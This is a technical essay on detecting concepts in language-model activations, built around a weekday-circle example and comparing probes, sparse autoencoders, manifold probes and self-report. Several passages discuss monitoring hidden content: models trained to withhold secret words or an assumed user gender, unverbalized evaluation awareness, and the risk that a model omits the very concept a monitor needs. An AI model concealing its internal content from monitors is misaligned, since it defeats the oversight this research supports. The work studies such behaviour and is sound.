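Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and let u be Thursday's point. The simplest detector projects an activation onto Thursday's direction:

s(h) = h · u.

A day k steps from Thursday then scores cos(2πk/7).

| Day | Steps from Thursday | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday, Friday | 1 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday, Saturday | 2 | −0.22 |
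| Monday, Sunday | 3 | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.81, halfway between the two highest scores, isolates Thursday. Building this detector requires labelled activations but no knowledge of the circle, because a probe trained to separate Thursday from the other days would find a suitable direction.

The detector fails when the model is less certain. In Llama 3.1 8B, hedged sentences split between two days pulled activations 23% closer to the centre on average. If this happens to Thursday's activation, the score drops to 0.77 and the detector misses it. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would catch this Thursday, but it would also produce a false alarm for any Friday that lies 13% further out than usual. Dividing the score by the length of h fixes this by making the score depend only on the angle, but an activation very near the centre, which carries hardly any information about the day, could then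 get a perfect score.

A detector of this type can't pick out every combination of days. Suppose a town collects rubbish on Mondays and Thursdays, and we want to detect collection days. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so the days on either side of it are always consecutive. Monday and Thursday aren't consecutive, so no line in the plane can separate them from the other five days.

Extra dimensions can help separate Monday and Thursday from the other days. For example, the activations might also contain a second circle, on which each day sits at twice its usual angle. The order round that circle would be Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, and back to Monday. Monday and Thursday would then be neighbours, so one straight cut would separate them from the rest. Researchers have to check a model's activations to find out whether it has this second circle.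 If it doesn't, they can still run separate detectors for Monday and Thursday and answer yes if either responds.

#### When the context changes

The surrounding text can also shift all seven activations together. If it adds a vector c to each of them, every score changes by c · u. A shift of more than 0.19 in Thursday's direction makes Wednesday and Friday trigger the detector, and an equal shift the other way makes it miss Thursday. This margin is small because activations for the same weekday in web text typically lay 0.65 radii from their average. Researchers can correct for the shift by swapping all seven days into the same sentence and subtracting their average, but they have to know which word to swap, and if they know that, they have little need for a detector.

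Shifts between datasets cause similar problems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on a model built to study whether a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. One direction, calculated from contrasting examples, reached 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have made it look like an excellent detector.

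More complicated detectors don't necessarily perform better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model had read instructions that an attacker had planted in its input. Linear probes on a single layer reached AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.972 on held-out data. Small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, reached 0.892 to 0.947 on the same layers.

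### How reading vectors, probes and prompts compare

AxBench was the first large comparison of these methods. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The test texts included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

Several of the methods produce a reading vector, a direction onto which researchers project activations to score a concept. These methods include difference in means, linear probes, and linear artificial tomography (LAT). LAT takes the differences between randomly paired activations and finds the direction in which those differences vary most.

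| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompting another model to judge the text | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| LAT | 0.712 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The gap between the best reading vectors and prompting is small, but we can't conclude much from it. A classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the methods that use activations, so the benchmark mostly tests concepts that are visible in the text. The prompting method also uses a separate model to read the passage, so it doesn't test whether a model can report its own state.

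The two results for sparse autoencoders came from the same dictionaries. Features chosen by their automatically written descriptions performed poorly, scoring 0.695, while features chosen using labelled texts scored 0.917. Much of the problem therefore lay in the descriptions.

#### Newer comparisons

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) divides activations into regions instead of looking for directions. Each region forms around an activation the model produced on real text. A new activation joins the nearest region, or starts its own if none is close enough. The method then uses labelled texts to pick the region that best matches a concept. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.937 on AxBench's 500 concepts, compared with 0.946 for linear probes and 0.921 for prompting. A region is well suited to detecting a concept like Thursday, whose activations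 form a cluster.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, had a language model agent build the detector. Given only a concept's name, the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed as little as possible apart from the concept, then took the difference between the average activations of the two sides. On ten AxBench concepts, this direction scored 0.892, compared with 0.877 for an activation oracle and 0.704 for a sparse autoencoder. On hard negatives alone, the direction's score fell only to 0.856 and the oracle's to 0.756, which suggests that the oracle had relied partly on superficial cues. However, each concept had only two to eight hard negatives.

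The most relevant comparison here is between a model's activations and its own answers. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used sentences from company reports and news articles that experts had labelled for environmental, social and governance content. They asked four models whether each sentence was about the topic, and trained linear probes on the same models' activations. The table gives the accuracy, with the range across the four models where there is one.

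| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.864–0.930 | 0.804–0.836 | 0.756–0.842 |
| Strongest concept vector | 0.892–0.936 | 0.818–0.868 | 0.770–0.846 |
| Linear probe | 0.943–0.951 | 0.915–0.922 | 0.859–0.863 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.856 |

The probes beat the models' own answers in all twelve comparisons, but this doesn't show that the models contain information their answers leave out. The probes were trained on labelled examples that showed where the experts drew the line between, say, governance and ordinary business news, whereas the models answered without that information. On environmental sentences, most of the difference comes from where the line is drawn. Llama 3.1 8B's answers had an accuracy of 0.864 but an AUROC of 0.969, close to the probe's 0.985, so the model ranked the sentences well but its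 cut-off was in the wrong place. For governance, the cut-off doesn't explain the whole gap, since the AUROCs were 0.830 to 0.861 for the answers and 0.909 to 0.913 for the probes. Even there, counting words was almost as accurate as probing. The table also compares results on different sets of sentences, because Hazenoot and colleagues scored the answers on 500 sentences and the probes on all 2,000.

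#### From a score to an alarm

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks texts. In the weekday example, the hedged Thursday scores 0.77 and still outranks every other day, so the AUROC would be 1 even though the detector misses Thursday. Accuracy, however, can understate how useful a detector could be. Bauer and colleagues describe an activation oracle that had an accuracy of 0.50 on a yes-or-no task because it tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Its AUROC was 0.83, so a better threshold would have made it useful.

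The threshold matters more when a concept is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the texts that contain a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one text in a hundred contains the concept, the detector correctly flags 90 out of 10,000 texts and wrongly flags 495, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

A detector for long texts must also combine scores from many tokens. If "Thursday" scores 1 and the other 99 tokens of a passage score 0, the maximum is 1 but the average is 0.01. An attention probe, one of the types compared in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), learns how much weight to give each token.

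None of these benchmarks tests the detection of individual weekdays. *MAxBench*, a successor to AxBench, includes weekdays but scores steering, on a scale from 0 to 2. In Gemma 3 27B, the fitted weekday curve scored 1.93, prompting 1.87 and a single direction 1.33. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored highest (1.86), and the best flat subspace (1.81) beat the curve (1.71). A single direction is clearly a poor summary of the seven days, but these results don't show which method would best detect one of them.

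### Finding a shape in the activations

A detector for Thursday can work without anyone knowing that the model represents the weekdays in a circle. Finding the circle is a different task, and researchers have approached it both with and without labels.

#### Without labels

Sparse autoencoders rebuild each activation x from a few dictionary vectors. If these vectors are the rows of D and z lists how strongly each one is active, training minimises

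‖x − zD‖² + λR(z),

where R penalises having many active vectors, or features. The authors of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguish two ways in which features can represent a curve or circle. In the first, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the shape, and their changing strengths give the position. In tiling, different features cover different stretches, as one feature for Thursday and another for Friday would.

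None of the five types of sparse autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B captured the shapes compactly. Each shape was spread over more features than its number of dimensions required, and many of the features overlapped. On the weekday circle, individual features responded to particular days. For calendar years, some features responded to years with the same last digit and others to years in the same decade. A sparse autoencoder can therefore have a feature that detects Thursday well but no single feature that represents the whole circle.

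To recover a shape, researchers have to work out which features belong together. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done in GPT-2, didn't separate those for days, colours and temperatures. What did was how often features were active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ bᵢ sᵢ ),

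where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number bᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two features. Features for Thursday and Friday should rarely be active together, which gives them a strongly negative link. A negative link can thus be a sign that two features belong to the same shape.

The method recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had listed, which follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The researchers still consider the method unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing. They describe it as a workaround until better tools exist.

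#### With labels

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from a concept with known values, such as the year in which a song came out. The method assumes that an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the year and a part that depends on everything else. An ordinary probe tries to predict the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year the activations can predict. Given activations xᵢ with years zᵢ, it looks for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

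Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)²,

with penalties for large weights and for functions that wiggle too much. It requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise it could always succeed with f = 0. It then looks for another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. On a perfect circle it should find the cosine and sine of the angle. A final regression finds the direction uₖ that goes with each function, which gives the curve

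φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The activations traced a curve that bends through several dimensions, which makes detection easier than it would be on a straight line. On a line, no single cut could separate the 1980s from both the 1970s and the 1990s. The bends make the decades approximately separable, for the same reason that a second circle would separate Monday and Thursday from the other days. But the separation is far from perfect, because when Modell looked for functions that each pick out one stretch of time, the activations explained only 34 to 44% of the functions' variation in new examples.

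He also tested whether the model uses the curve. Adding the curve's vector for a target year at the last token of a title made the model more likely to give a release date near that year. The effect peaked at layers 8 and 14 and was gone by layer 20, but the years remained about as readable in the later layers as in the middle ones. A detector at layer 25 could therefore read the year from an activation that no longer affects the answer, probably because later tokens already have the information.

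The Manifold Probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for a large model. But like the method of Bhalla and colleagues, it needs no description from the model.

### Would asking the model be enough?

Because a model can't describe its weekday circle, we have to read its activations to find out whether Thursday is present.

The argument confuses the format of a representation with its content. A model that has never correctly described its geometry can still answer "Thursday" when someone asks which day a text is about. This first-order readout may be enough for much of what people want to detect. The AxBench results support this, since a model that only read the text did almost as well as the best probes.

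A description of a representation's format is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting which concept is present. Even if a model could describe its weekday circle perfectly, down to the layer and radius, the description would be the same on every run, so we couldn't use it to find out whether the model is currently representing Thursday or Monday.

Reading activations is still useful, partly because a probe usually takes much less compute than a second model that reads every text. More importantly, some content never reaches the output. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes adds two numbers correctly and then converts the total into the wrong month, and a reader who sees only the month can't recover the total. Researchers know the correct label from arithmetic in this case, so they can check a detector without relying on the model's output.

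Models can also withhold content. Some, for example, are trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to identify the word in 20 such models without access to their replies. An activation oracle found it in 80% of cases, their own agent in 73% and a sparse autoencoder in 51%, with related guesses such as "music" for "song" counted as correct. Other models were trained to assume that the user was a man or a woman without acknowledging it, and the agent identified the assumed gender correctly 94% of the time.

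These successes came under easier conditions than a real case would offer. Rumbelow found regions related to the secret in 19 of 21 such models, but did so by comparing each model with its original version and inspecting the new regions with the secret already known. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that linear probes predicted the secret very accurately, but warns that the probes may have recognised the individual models. Activations from the same model appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to identify the model that hides *ship* without detecting the concept of a ship. Testing the probe on models absent from its training data would rule this out. Results for unspoken evaluation awareness are much weaker, so a secret from a short list of words may be unusually easy to find.

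### Unable or unwilling

When a model doesn't report something in its activations, it may be unable to, or it may have learned not to give a report that it could give under other conditions. A single missing or false report looks the same in both cases.

The models with secret words are unwilling in this sense. Their hints depend on the word, so it must influence what they write, but training taught them not to state it. A model that gives a wrong month is closer to being unable to report the sum behind its answer, at least when it has to answer at once, since nothing suggests that training taught it to hide the sum.

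To tell whether a model cannot report a concept or can but doesn't, researchers can change how easy or safe the report is to give without changing its content. They could ask for the first letter of the word, for a rhyme, or for a choice between several options. If any of these elicits the content, the model was able to express it. Researchers can also alter the model. Removing Gemma 3 27B's refusal direction, for example, greatly increased how often it reported injected concepts, which suggests that learned denial had hidden part of an existing ability. If every attempt fails, inability becomes more likely, but a better question might still succeed. Success after training the model to report is harder to interpret, because the training may have removed a habit of denial or created a new ability.

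Inability is the more natural explanation for a model's failure to describe the weekday circle. Developers have little reason to train a model to conceal how it arranges the days, and a model can't conceal a fact it has no access to. It would be a mistake to treat this failure as concealment, or to infer from it that the model can't report the concept Thursday or that it would report a dangerous plan if it had one.

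How researchers can build a detector also depends on whether the model is unwilling or unable to report the content. If it is only unwilling, they may be able to collect labels in situations where it does report the content, train a probe there, and use the probe where the model withholds it. This works only if the representation stays much the same between the two situations, and the results on context shifts give reason to doubt that. If the model is unable, there are no truthful reports to learn from, so the labels have to come from the text, from a calculation such as 10 + 20, or from content that researchers insert themselves.

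### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

Self-description is more promising for identifying which concepts to detect than for detecting them. A supervised detector finds only the concepts it was trained to detect, so a monitor with 500 excellent probes will miss a concept that has no probe. A model that could report what else it is representing might name that concept.

There are other ways to find unlisted concepts, as the shape for measurement error shows. Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent searches 26 million stored activations for those most similar to a new one. It reads the texts they came from, proposes a theme, removes the corresponding direction from the new activation and searches again. It found more of the main themes in encyclopedia passages and summaries of American bills than a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle did. It did poorly on the bills at first because the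 stored texts included too few legal documents for any nearby activation to match the bills' subjects. Adding legal texts solved this, but only because the researchers knew what was missing.

With each of these methods, someone also has to name the resulting group of features or texts. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels they used tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. The model's own suggestions could help. If it suggested "uncertainty about measurements" for a group of features, researchers would have a hypothesis that might take them much longer to form from examples.

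Researchers wouldn't have to trust a model that suggests concepts to look for. Given a concept's name, an agent can write 25 contrasting pairs of sentences and build a direction from them, which researchers can then test on new texts and hard negatives. If the direction fails, they can discard the suggestion with little work lost. Even an unreliable model is therefore useful, so long as some of its suggestions are right and wouldn't have occurred to anyone else. However, these tests can't show what the model leaves out, and an unwilling model could leave out exactly the concept that a monitor most needs. The model also only has to name the concept, so it could propose "uncertainty about measurements" without being able to tell whether its activations arrange the degrees of uncertainty on a line, a curve or a ring.
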